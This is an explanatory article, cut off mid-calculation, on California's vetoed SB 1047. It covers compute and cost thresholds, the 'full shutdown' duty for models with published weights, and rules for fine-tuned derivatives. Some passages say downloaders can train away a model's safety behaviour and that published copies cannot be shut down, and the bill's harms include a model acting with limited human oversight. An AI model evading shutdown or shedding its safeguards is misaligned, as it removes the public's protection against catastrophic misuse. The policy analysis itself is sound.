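# California's SB 1047: the shutdown and derivative-model rules, and the open-source campaign against the bill

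## What was SB 1047, and which models would it have covered?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required companies training the largest AI models to plan for catastrophic misuse, test for it, and keep the ability to shut a model down. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses of the Legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Much of the fight over the bill concerned models that anyone can download. Once a company has published a model, it no longer holds the only copy, and people disagreed about what the state could fairly require of the company after that.

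### Weights, downloads and training compute

An AI model of this kind consists mostly of numbers called weights. The enrolled text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version the Legislature sent to the governor, defines a weight as a numerical parameter, adjusted in training, that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights, the numbers that are set during training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, describes that process. In the first stage, pre-training, Meta trained the model to predict the next word across 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), making small changes to the weights to correct its errors. The resulting model did not yet follow instructions. Meta then trained it further, in several rounds, on example answers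 and on human judgments of which answers were better, and added safety measures at the same stage. Further training of a finished model on additional data is called fine-tuning. It changes the weights, and people outside the company can do it too if they have the weights.

A company can let people use a model while keeping the weights on its own servers. Users send in text through a website or a programming interface, and the servers return the answer. The company can log requests, add filters, close an account, or withdraw the model from everyone at once. In an open-weight release, the company posts the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with the 405B model. Each copy runs on machines the downloader owns or rents. Meta does not see how people use those copies and has no technical means of recalling them. A downloader can also fine-tune a copy, and may train away the safety behaviour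 Meta put in.

Opponents of the bill usually called models with published weights "open source". Strictly, an open-source model also needs an open licence and the release of more than its weights, and Meta released Llama 3 under its own licence. Wiener's first filed text, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined an "open-source artificial intelligence model" as one that is freely available and that people may freely modify and redistribute. The enrolled text has no such definition. Its duties depended on a model's size and cost, and applied whether or not the developer published the weights.

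Size here means computation. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total number used in training is the usual measure of a model's scale. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for every weight and every token. For Llama 3.1 405B that gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11 weights) × (1.56 × 10^13 tokens) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This matches the figure Meta published. The bill counted both integer and floating-point operations, so switching from one to the other would not have exempted a model.

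### What the bill aimed to prevent

Wiener had outlined the approach in an earlier bill, SB 294, which his office announced in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Under that bill, AI labs would have had to test their most advanced models and tell the state how they planned to respond to any dangers they found, and they would have faced strong liability for damage from foreseeable risks. SB 1047 turned that outline into detailed duties. It had three "sponsors", the term in California for outside groups that promote a bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth-led organisation.

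Wiener's office argued that California should act partly because nobody else would. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* described Congress as paralysed and the future of President Biden's executive order on AI as doubtful. It listed attacks on critical infrastructure and new biological weapons among the dangers, and included endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning.

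All of these harms were already crimes, which raised the question of why the state should regulate the model and not only the person who misuses it. At a town hall with Wiener, Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action argued that a terrorist group will not stop because its plan is illegal, and that prosecution after a catastrophe comes too late. Wiener said he had turned down proposals to require companies to get a licence before training a large model, because he did not want the government deciding which models people may train. The news site Transformer covered the event in *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*.

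The bill's name for the damage it aimed to prevent was "critical harm". The enrolled text lists four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
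- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where the conduct causes death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property, and would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

These thresholds are high. A cyberattack on a power company that cost $50 million and killed nobody would have fallen well short. But the bill set no number for "mass casualties", and a court would have had some discretion in interpreting the fourth item.

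A harm counted if a covered model had "caused or materially enabled" it. "Materially enabled" covered harm that somebody else did with the model's help, which is the main worry about downloadable weights. Three exclusions narrowed the definition. The first excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a model that repeated the contents of a public textbook would not have met the definition. Another covered model did not count as "elsewhere". The second excluded harm done by a model in combination with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to what the software could do. The third excluded harm that did not result from the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model.

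The bill as introduced had a similar list of harms but based its duties on whether a model had a "hazardous capability". A model had one if people could use it to cause such a harm in a way that would be significantly more difficult without a covered model. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

### The coverage test

Almost every duty in the bill applied only to the developer of a "covered model". In the enrolled text a newly trained model was covered if it met both of these conditions:

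- its training used more than 10^26 operations;
- that computing power cost more than $100 million, at the average market price of cloud computing when training began.

The developer estimated the cost, and the estimate had to be reasonable. Salaries and data did not count towards the $100 million. The estimate used market prices for computing, even if the developer owned the chips or had a discount. A separate test with lower thresholds applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model on a very large scale.

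At a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations, training a model with 10^26 operations costs $100 million, so the model reaches both thresholds at once. The operation count decides whether a model is covered when computing costs more than that, and the dollar figure decides when it costs less. At fifty cents, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations and stay outside the law. Computing tends to get cheaper, so the cost condition would by itself have increased the amount of computing a developer could use before a model was covered.

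California's Government Operations Agency would have had to reset the operation count by regulation every year from 2027. It could not have changed the dollar figure, which would have risen only with inflation. However low the agency set the operation count, it could not have extended the bill to a new model that cost less than $100 million in computing. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, emphasized in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) that only the Legislature could have changed the dollar figure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also emphasized this in its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

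The introduced text had no cost condition. It covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", and also any model that one could reasonably expect to perform similarly on the standard benchmarks, the tests that researchers use to compare models. A further clause took in a model that fell below the mark on one particular benchmark but had similar general capability. (The words "in 2024" were a slip, at least where they stood. Read literally, they could have confined the operation count to models trained that year. Wiener agreed to take them out of that clause, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), written for a hearing on April 2.)

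Biden's executive order had already used the number 10^26. The performance clause was more of a problem because training methods improve. A result that takes 10^26 operations one year takes fewer a few years later, so the law would gradually have covered cheaper models from smaller companies. Critics raised this point, as MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* recounts, and Wiener promised a cost condition at the town hall. The June 5 version, which CalMatters' *SB 1047* reproduces with its deletions marked, added that condition, set at $100 million, and removed the performance clause.

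Some supporters of regulation told MultiState's readers' side of the story differently: 

a limit to the largest and best-funded models, they argued, weakened the bill and would shorten its useful life. They had a point. A company could now read its status off its own computing costs, before training began, but a cheap model with the same dangerous abilities as a covered one would have escaped.

### Whether any model had reached the threshold

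No publicly known model met the bill's test for coverage while the Legislature was debating it. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 38 percent of the compute threshold. Wiener's office said in February that covered models would be substantially more powerful than any that then existed, and the Future of Life Institute found in August that none were available yet.

That conclusion rests partly on estimates, because many companies do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of models, calculates compute where it can from the number of weights and the amount of data, or from the chips and the length of the training run. Where a company has disclosed neither, Epoch AI infers the figure from benchmark results. By its estimates, the first model above 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025,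 within five months of the veto. Extrapolating the trend, it projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Those projections do not account for the bill's cost condition.

So the bill would have placed no duties on Meta for the Llama models already downloaded, but the next generation might have been covered. Meta had used almost 50 times as much computation for the 405B model as for the largest Llama 2, and a model trained with about 2.6 times the computation of the 405B would have crossed the bill's computation threshold. Developers who built on Meta's releases had reason to ask whether Meta would publish the weights of a covered model.

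### The main duties

Under the bill, before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training and of the copies it controlled, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for the risk of critical harm and when it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, including for modified versions. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor had to check compliance every year. The developer had to report any safety incident within 72 hours to the state's Attorney General, who could sue over violations. The bill also protected employees who reported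 dangers or breaches of the law.

The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It defined such a cluster as one capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, a speed at which 10^26 operations would take about twelve days. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community, would have had to approve the agency's changes to the thresholds. The bill also called for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access for researchers and startups.

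### The bill's course in 2024

The dates and votes below follow the action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

- **February 7:** Wiener introduces the bill.
- **May 21:** The Senate passes it, 32–1.
- **June 5 to July 3:** Amendments during the Assembly's policy committee stage produce three new versions.
- **August 15:** The Assembly Appropriations Committee approves the bill with further amendments, 11–3. They appear in the version of August 19, and another version follows on August 22.
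- **August 28:** The Assembly passes the bill, 48–16.
- **August 29:** The Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes, 30–9.
- **September 29:** Newsom vetoes the bill.

Wiener's office gave slightly different counts for the last two votes, 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29–9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The bill went through twelve published versions in seven months, counting the introduced and enrolled texts, and some public criticism addressed wording that a later version had already changed.

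## What did the shutdown requirement demand of a model anyone can download?

The final version required the developer to be able to stop the training of a covered model and to stop every copy the developer controlled, but it didn't apply to copies that other people had downloaded. Earlier versions were much less clear, and the Senate passed wording that could be read as covering every copy in the world.

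### The wording that passed the Senate

The bill as introduced defined "full shutdown" as "the cessation of operation of a covered model, including all copies and derivative models". Derivative models were, roughly, copies, modified versions and combinations of the model with other software. The shutdown had to cover all computers and storage devices "within custody, control, or possession of a person", including those provided remotely by agreement, such as rented cloud servers.

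The shutdown requirement was unclear because the words "a person" could be read in two ways. The bill defined a person as any individual, company or other nongovernmental group. On a broad reading, a developer had to be able to stop a copy on a stranger's laptop, because the stranger was also a person. On a narrow reading, "a person" meant whoever had the duty to carry out the shutdown, so a developer had to be able to stop only the copies on machines it owned, held or rented.

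The narrow reading, under which a full shutdown covered only the developer's own copies, was plausible. The introduced text required both developers and operators of large computing clusters to be capable of a full shutdown, and it let a court order one. A drafter who wanted a single definition for all these uses might well have settled on "a person". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a commentary sympathetic to the bill, took the narrow meaning to have been the intent all along. But nothing in the definition imposed that limit, and "all copies" suggested a broader meaning. A company about to publish a model that had cost it $100 million to train would not have wanted to rely on a drafter's probable intent.

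The April 8 version of the bill repeats this wording. The changes marked in the June 5 version show that it was still in the May 16 text, which the Senate passed five days later.

### Why published weights seemed unable to comply

A developer can shut down a model in its own data centre by stopping the program that runs it or cutting the power. It can do neither on a downloader's machine, which may not be connected to the internet. If the developer builds an off switch into its software, the downloader can run the model with different software. The developer could also train the model to stop when it receives a certain signal, but the downloader can train that behaviour away or never send the signal.

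The introduced text's definition of "developer" also left out end users and application developers who used somebody else's model, so they had no shutdown duty even though they could turn off the copies they ran. On the broad reading, the duty would have fallen on the company that had published the weights, which had no means of shutting down copies on other people's machines.

The California Chamber of Commerce argued in its letter opposing the bill that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities "into their models" and might be liable for uses they could not control, which would make it harder for them to release models openly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June 18 hearing quotes the letter and describes the shutdown requirement as a source of "constant consternation for the open-source community".

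The objection was sound on the broad reading, but it did not apply to every open-weight model. Under the introduced text, the duty lasted only until the developer could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably rule out the model having a hazardous capability or coming close to having one. A developer could therefore have kept an off switch during training, tested the finished model, made the determination and published the weights without keeping any ability to shut the model down.

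The determination was harder to make for a model with published weights, however. It had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. The developer of a model that was safe only with its filters on could not have made the determination. The developer might still have released the model through its own website, with the filters on and a shutdown capability in place, but publishing the weights would have left it unable to shut down every copy. For such models, the broad reading amounted to a ban on open release.

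### How the Assembly versions narrowed it

Wiener first limited the shutdown duty in the June 5 amendments, about two weeks after the Senate vote. The new definition replaced "a person" with "a nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster". A nonderivative model developer was the company that had made the original model. The definition no longer covered copies on a downloader's laptop or office server.

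A downloaded copy on a large cloud service was still a problem, because the cloud company operated a computing cluster. A separate exemption in the June 5 version excluded from a full shutdown any model that somebody had access to under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated. This covered copies released on standard terms that anyone could accept, which is how companies usually publish weights.

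Mowshowitz thought this settled the matter, and wrote that anyone who still called the shutdown rule an issue for open weights was talking nonsense. CalChamber disagreed, calling the exclusions unnecessarily difficult to interpret and "altogether insufficient". It was right at least about the drafting. Public chatbot users also accept standard terms without negotiating. If those terms counted as a licence, the exemption might have covered the developer's own hosted service, which was the copy it could most easily switch off.

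The Assembly privacy committee agreed that the definition needed work and proposed to replace it altogether. Under the committee's text, a full shutdown meant stopping "any of the following":

- "The training of a covered model."
- "A covered model."
- "All covered model derivatives controlled by a developer."

The licence exemption and the list of computers and storage devices were removed. The committee's stated reasons were to let developers put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trained or ran a model, instead of in the model itself, and to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control. The analysis added that the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

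The new definition also had faults. Because it used the word "any", a developer that could stop only a training run arguably had the capability for a full shutdown. The words about control applied only to derivatives, which included unmodified copies of a covered model, so the committee could reasonably have assumed that downloaded copies were outside the duty. But an exact copy of a covered model is also, on any ordinary understanding, a covered model, and the definition did not limit "a covered model" to those the developer controlled. A summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, which described the requirement as a "kill switch", repeated the three-part definition, including this gap. The summary dates from before the August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office, from the bill.

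Both faults were gone by the August 22 version, which required the cessation of "all of the following" and whose middle item now read "A covered model controlled by a developer". The enrolled text has the same definition.

The Assembly reduced the number of copies the duty covered but increased the number of models. By June 5 the positive safety determination had become a "limited duty exemption" with a somewhat easier test. The committee then abolished the exemption. CalChamber had complained that a developer could hardly judge a model before training it, and the committee also thought it made little sense to exempt some very large models from a bill that treated size as a sign of risk. From then on, a developer needed a shutdown capability for every covered model, no matter how harmless tests showed it to be.

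### What a developer still had to do

The enrolled text required a developer to have a shutdown capability before it began to train a covered model. The timing matters because somebody may steal a model during training, or the model may act in ways nobody asked for during a test, so it can be dangerous before release. The shutdown had to be possible "promptly", a word the bill did not define. For a company that trains and runs models on its own machines, much of this would have been ordinary engineering, since operators stop and restart large training runs anyway. The harder part was probably keeping track of every copy, including those its own staff had made for experiments.

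The bill left each developer to specify what would oblige it to shut a model down. The developer's safety and security protocol had to describe in detail "the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". In the introduced version, these were the conditions that would "require" one. It is hard to judge whether the change softened the rule, because the final bill also obliged the developer to implement its protocol as written, so a company that had promised to shut a model down after a certain test result would have broken the law by not doing so.

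A developer could have written its shutdown conditions narrowly, but other provisions made that riskier. The developer had to review its protocol every year and publish it, with redactions only to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information. The Attorney General could ask for the full version.

The developer would not always have made the decision to shut a model down. The bill as introduced expressly allowed a court to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model and its weights. These remedies differ because a model that has stopped running can start again as long as somebody has the file. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the August changes removed both from the list of remedies. The enrolled text still allowed injunctions and any other relief a court thought appropriate, so a judge could probably have ordered either one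 in a serious enough case.

The enrolled bill also required the developer to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously damage security, the economy, public health or safety in California. For example, an electricity company might depend on the model to balance its grid. The developer did not have to consider disruption to a retailer or a newspaper unless the effects were severe enough to meet that definition.

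This clause fits awkwardly with the definition. It mentions the risk of shutting down "particular covered model derivatives", as if the developer could leave the electricity company's version running. But a full shutdown meant stopping every version under the developer's control. Leaving one running would have been a partial shutdown, which the bill did not name or regulate. Perhaps the drafters had timing and advance warning in mind. The clause did not forbid a shutdown or give customers a right to notice.

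### The separate duty on computing clusters

As introduced, the bill separately required operators of large computing clusters to be able to carry out a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency", without defining an emergency. In the final version, when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control".

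The rule for computing clusters applied regardless of who had trained the model, whether the customer had downloaded it, or whether it was a covered model. If a criminal group had downloaded a published model, rented an enormous amount of computing in California and run thousands of copies for a cyberattack, the cluster operator, but not the company that published the weights, would have been required to be able to stop those copies. This was the only shutdown requirement in the enrolled text that plainly extended to copies outside the developer's control.

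It would have caught few of them. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, and a customer who rented a handful of servers would have stayed below the mark, at least at first. How long the operator should keep counting is another matter. The smallest cluster that the bill covered could perform 10^20 operations per second. A customer who used one percent of it would need this long to reach 10^26 operations:

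10^26 operations ÷ 10^18 operations per second = 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years

The bill set no period for adding up a customer's use. It also set no conditions for an operator's use of the shutdown capability, whereas a developer had to write such conditions into its protocol. A downloader using its own machines would have dealt with no operator if those machines were too small to count as a cluster.

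### One model in four places

Suppose a company trains a covered model in its own data centre and then serves it to the public from there. It also places a copy on a cloud provider's servers, where business customers pay to use it, and publishes the weights, which thousands of people download. The table shows whether the company had to be able to stop the model in each place.

| Where the model is | Introduced text | Enrolled text |
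|---|---|---|
| In training | Yes, although the definition did not mention training | Yes, expressly |
| In the company's own data centre | Yes | Yes |
| On the cloud provider's servers | Yes, at least where the company rents the machines | Yes, if the company "controls" that copy |
| On the machines of people who downloaded it | Yes on the broad reading of "a person", no on the narrow one | No |

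Under the introduced text, each "yes" would have applied only until the company made a positive safety determination. The enrolled text had no such exemption, and the duty for the company's own copies would have continued as long as it ran them.

Suppose the company discovers, a month after release, that the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under the enrolled text, it must be able to shut down the copies in its data centre and probably those at the cloud provider, and its own protocol may oblige it to shut them down. People who use the model through those services would then lose access, but anyone who downloaded the weights, or got them from someone who did, could keep using it.

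### What "controlled" might have meant

The enrolled text did not define "control." The June 5 version had used the phrase "custody, control, or possession" and had expressly included machines provided remotely by agreement, but the enrolled text kept only "control." A court might have concluded that the Legislature meant to narrow the duty. It might equally have accepted the committee's explanation that the amendments would "simplify and clarify" the definition.

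The easiest case is a developer that runs the model on rented servers in its own account. The cloud provider owns the hardware, but the developer can stop the model at any time. Most judges would have found that the developer had control.

A cloud provider might instead hold the weights, run the model itself and sell access to its own customers, paying the developer a share. If the contract gives the developer a technical means of withdrawing the model, the developer probably controls it. If the developer can only end the licence and ask the provider to stop, the answer depends on whether a legal right amounts to control. The same question comes up when a bank negotiates a licence and runs its copy on its own servers.

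There is a good argument that a legal right alone was not enough for "control". Licences for published weights can also end the permission of anyone who breaks their terms. If that gave the developer control, the definition would again have covered thousands of downloaded copies, and the developer would again have had a duty it could not carry out. The committee had said that it wanted to prevent this. It described the duty as one to shut down models that developers "themselves control", which suggests a practical ability to stop a model.

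Under that reading, a developer could have reduced its duty by giving up control, for instance by handing weights to a cloud provider under a contract that gave it no way to withdraw them. The bill did let courts disregard corporate structures that affiliated companies had set up to avoid liability, but an independent cloud provider is not an affiliate. The developer would still have had its general duty of reasonable care, but the shutdown rule by itself gave it no reason to keep control of its licensed copies.

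The definition also has a smaller ambiguity. It refers to copies controlled by "a developer", while other parts of the bill say "the developer". If two rival companies had each trained a covered model, and one ran a downloaded copy of the other's, that copy would be controlled by a developer, though not the one that made it. Read literally, the bill would have required the original company to be able to switch off its rival's servers. A court would probably not have accepted this reading, but changing "a" to "the" would have ruled it out.

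The rule was clearer for stolen weights. Once a thief had copied the file to another machine, the developer no longer controlled that copy, so the shutdown duty in the final bill did not cover it. The developer would still have had to report the theft as a safety incident.

### The remaining objection, and the price of the amendment

The amendments answered one part of CalChamber's complaint, since developers no longer had to be able to shut down copies they did not control. But CalChamber had also argued that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm", and not with a developer who could neither foresee nor block every use. The committee's reassurance about kill switches did not address that argument. In the enrolled text, the shutdown duty, some of the security measures and the reporting of incidents that affected derivatives applied only to what the developer controlled.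 Developers still had to take reasonable care, before release, that the model and its derivatives would not cause critical harm, whether or not they controlled those derivatives. Opponents who still complained in September that the bill required a kill switch in downloadable models were wrong, but the bill did leave developers partly answerable for what others did with those models.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, objected that the shutdown rule exempted open-weight models because they could not meet the safety need behind it. He agreed that a developer had no duty to shut down a copy in somebody else's hands, and pointed out that this made an open-weight model impossible to shut down. The reporting rule changed in the same way, so a developer did not have to report an incident if someone had modified a downloaded copy and misused it.

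The bill required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies of a model it still ran, which meant every copy if it kept the weights private. If it published the weights, the copies other people ran were exempt. The logic of that limit is hard to fault, but nobody can recall the exempt copies, and a person who wants to misuse a model without the developer watching would choose one of them.

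Still, the amendment did not remove a working safeguard, because no developer had the means to shut down a downloaded copy under the original wording either. On the broad reading, that wording could have discouraged companies from publishing the weights of models they could not show to be safe. Losing that deterrent is a real loss to people who think such models should stay private, but not to those who think the state should not restrict publication through a shutdown rule. After the amendment, the bill had to address the danger of downloadable copies before release, when the developer still held the only copies. It did so partly by making the developer consider what other people might turn the model into.

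## Who would have answered for a fine-tuned copy?

The company that trained the original model would have answered for a fine-tuned copy in nearly every case. Under the enrolled text, responsibility would have passed to the person who fine-tuned the copy only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million in computing. The version that passed the Senate had no such threshold, and other earlier versions set it differently.

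A developer's responsibility for modified copies would mostly have been to take reasonable care, before releasing a model, over what people might turn it into. The developer would not have had to guarantee that no modified copy would ever do harm.

### A definition with no upper limit

The bill as introduced on February 7 defined a "derivative model" as any model that was a derivative of another, including a "modified or unmodified copy" or a combination of a model with other software. It excluded only "an entirely independently trained" model.

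This definition set no limit on how much someone could change a model and still have a derivative. A law firm that trained a downloaded model on its own contracts for an afternoon would have had one. So would a company that trained the same model further with more computing power than the original developer had used, because the company would not have trained the result entirely independently.

The label mattered because the bill placed its main duties on the developer of a covered model "that is not a derivative model". Before release, that developer needed reasonable safeguards to stop people from causing critical harm with a derivative, or from using the model to create a derivative that caused it. It also had to give "reasonable requirements" to the developers of derivatives, presumably through licence terms. Fine-tuners had almost no duties.

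Read literally, the definition could also produce an absurd result. Suppose a startup publishes a small model, and a large company downloads it and trains it with another 10^27 operations. The result is big enough to be a covered model, but as a modified copy it is also a derivative. The duties before release fell on the developer of "the nonderivative version", which was the startup, so the large company would not have had to test its model. A court would probably have looked for a way around this, though the definition didn't provide one.

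The April 16 version has the same definition, word for word. The changes marked in the June 5 version show that the definition was also in the May 16 text, which the Senate passed.

### From a percentage to a fixed number

MultiState's account of the June amendments describes derivative models as a sticking point. Wiener responded in the June 5 version by adding a second exception, under which a model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. Mowshowitz discussed the change under the heading "The Big Fix" and wanted one clarification, that "fine-tuning" included further training of the general kind that developers do in pre-training.

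Because the threshold was a percentage, it rose with the amount of computing used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold was 2.5 × 10^25. For one trained with 10^27, it was 2.5 × 10^26, so a fine-tuner could use ten times as much computing before taking over responsibility. The fine-tuner also had to know how much computing the original had taken, which many companies keep secret. The June 5 version therefore required any developer that released a model in a form others could fine-tune to give fine-tuners enough information to apply the test.

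Who became responsible above 25 percent was less clear. The fine-tuned model had to be a covered model in its own right, which meant more than 10^26 operations and $100 million. It easily met that test if the original training counted towards the total. If only the fine-tuner's own computing counted, a run of 3 × 10^25 operations could have ended the original developer's responsibility without making anyone else responsible.

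The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the percentage with a fixed number. Under the new definition in its analysis for June 18, fine-tuning a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations or more created a new covered model. Fine-tuning with fewer operations created a "covered model derivative", the term that replaced "derivative model". The committee also redefined "developer" to include anyone whose fine-tuning reached that threshold. In July, two law firms described the bill with the same threshold and no cost condition, Orrick (2024) for new covered models and Foley & Lardner (2024) for derivatives.

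For the smallest covered model, the fixed number equaled 30 percent of the original training computation, close to the June 5 version's threshold of more than 25 percent. That share fell as models grew, so someone fine-tuning a model trained with 10^27 operations would have become the developer at 3 percent. The fixed number would have let fine-tuners apply the test by counting their own operations, and the enrolled text dropped the requirement to tell them how much computing the original had taken. They would still have needed to know whether the original model was covered, but they could usually have found out, because developers of covered models had to publish their safety and security protocols.

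Wiener added the $10 million condition in August. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called it a permanent threshold to protect the open-source ecosystem in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. A person who spent less than that on fine-tuning had no obligations, and no agency could change the figure. The August 22 version and the enrolled text word the condition identically.

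| Text | When a fine-tuned copy stopped being a derivative |
|---|---|
| February 7 to May 16 | Never |
| June 5 | Above 25 percent of the original training compute |
| June 18 proposal, and the bill in July | From 3 × 10^25 operations |
| August 22 and enrolled | From 3 × 10^25 operations, if they also cost more than $10 million |

### The four kinds of derivative in the enrolled text

The enrolled text replaced the open-ended definition with a closed list. A covered model derivative was any of these:

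- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning";
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million;
- a copy combined with other software.

The bill counted an exact copy of a model as a derivative, so before publishing the weights, the developer would have had to consider what a stranger could do with the model unmodified.

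The bill defined a post-training modification as any change to a model's capabilities, such as giving it tools or data or removing its safeguards. Someone who connected a model to a web browser, or deleted a separate program that screened its answers, would have made a derivative without changing the weights. The bill set no upper limit on such changes, so the original developer would still have answered for the result even if another company had spent $100 million on them.

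The item on other software overlaps with the item on post-training modifications, because the bill also listed combining a model with software as one of those modifications. The software item covered most commercial products, since a company that builds a tutoring service or a coding tool puts a model inside a larger program.

### When the fine-tuner became the developer

Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model above both thresholds would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties. They would have needed the shutdown capability and the written protocol in place before they began fine-tuning. If they then published the new weights, they would have had to plan for the copies that other people made from those weights.

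According to Calvin, only a person's own computing counted toward the threshold. Several people may have worked on an open model, and the last of them may not know how much fine-tuning the others did. If two groups fine-tuned a model in turn, using 2 × 10^25 operations each, neither became a developer, even though their combined total passed the threshold. Calvin expected ordinary common-law rules to deal with groups that split their work on purpose.

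The original developer did not drop out altogether. Its protocol had to describe how its tests dealt with the possibility that somebody would use the model to "create another covered model" in a dangerous way. For derivatives, its duties went further, though some of them stopped at the copies it controlled:

| The original developer's duty | Derivatives it applied to |
|---|---|
| Protect against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | Those it controlled |
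| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | Those it controlled |
| Report safety incidents | Those it controlled |
| Write a protocol that includes tests of the risk from derivatives | All |
| Take reasonable care to add safeguards before release | All |
| Take reasonable care to make harms traceable to the model that caused them | All |
| Not release the model if a derivative poses an unreasonable risk | All |
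| Assess each year what harm derivatives might do | All, while the original or a derivative it controlled remained in use or available |

The tracing duty would have been hard to apply to published weights, because a developer has no logs from a stranger's computer to show whether the model produced a piece of malicious code. The bill required traceability only "to the extent reasonably possible".

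Causation also limited the original developer's responsibility. In Calvin's example, a criminal turns a safe covered model into a dangerous one. If the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the developer had not "materially enabled" the harm. Hardly any criminal could build a model that large from scratch, so taken literally the example would rarely have helped a developer. A developer could more realistically have argued that the criminal would have done equally well by downloading another model.

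### A gap between the two definitions

The August amendment seems to have contained a drafting mistake. Fine-tuning created a new covered model only if it met two conditions, at least 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million. Any fine-tuned copy that failed either condition should have been a derivative. But the drafters put the words "exceeds ten million dollars" into the definition of a derivative as well. Read literally, the two definitions left out every fine-tune that cost $10 million or less:

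| Fine-tuning of a covered model | $10 million or less | More than $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 × 10^25 operations | Neither | Derivative |
| 3 × 10^25 operations or more | Neither | New covered model |

Cheap fine-tunes are by far the most common kind, and they include most attempts to train away a model's safety behaviour. If the original developer had no duty to consider them, the derivative rule would not have covered the cases it was mainly meant for.

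Nobody seems to have wanted that result. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* assigned responsibility for fine-tunes costing less than $10 million to the original developer. The law firm Pillsbury listed fine-tuned models among the derivatives without mentioning a minimum cost. The drafters could have fixed the text by defining a derivative as a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations *or* at a cost of no more than $10 million.

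A court would probably have reached the same result without the repair. The bill required courts to read it liberally to further its purposes. Its definition of post-training modification included fine-tuning of any size, and the developer had to explain in its protocol how its tests dealt with such modifications. The developer also had to take reasonable care that the covered model itself did not materially enable critical harm. If a criminal spent $5,000 on fine-tuning a covered model and then used it in an attack, the original model had arguably enabled the attack, however the bill classified the copy.

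One might also argue that a fine-tuned copy is always "combined with other software", because a model cannot run without it. That reading would close the gap, but it would make the item on fine-tuning redundant, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a law redundant.

A smaller slip concerns inflation. From 2026 the $10 million figure in the definition of a covered model would have risen with consumer prices, though no agency could have changed it. The same figure in the definition of a derivative had no inflation adjustment, so the two would have diverged.

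### What 3 × 10^25 operations cost

As with newly trained models, the price of computing determined which of the two conditions was harder to meet. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2.50 an hour to rent. Then:

Operations per chip-hour: 4 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18

Chip-hours for 3 × 10^25 operations: 3 × 10^25 ÷ 1.44 × 10^18 ≈ 20.8 million

Cost: 20.8 million × $2.50 ≈ $52 million

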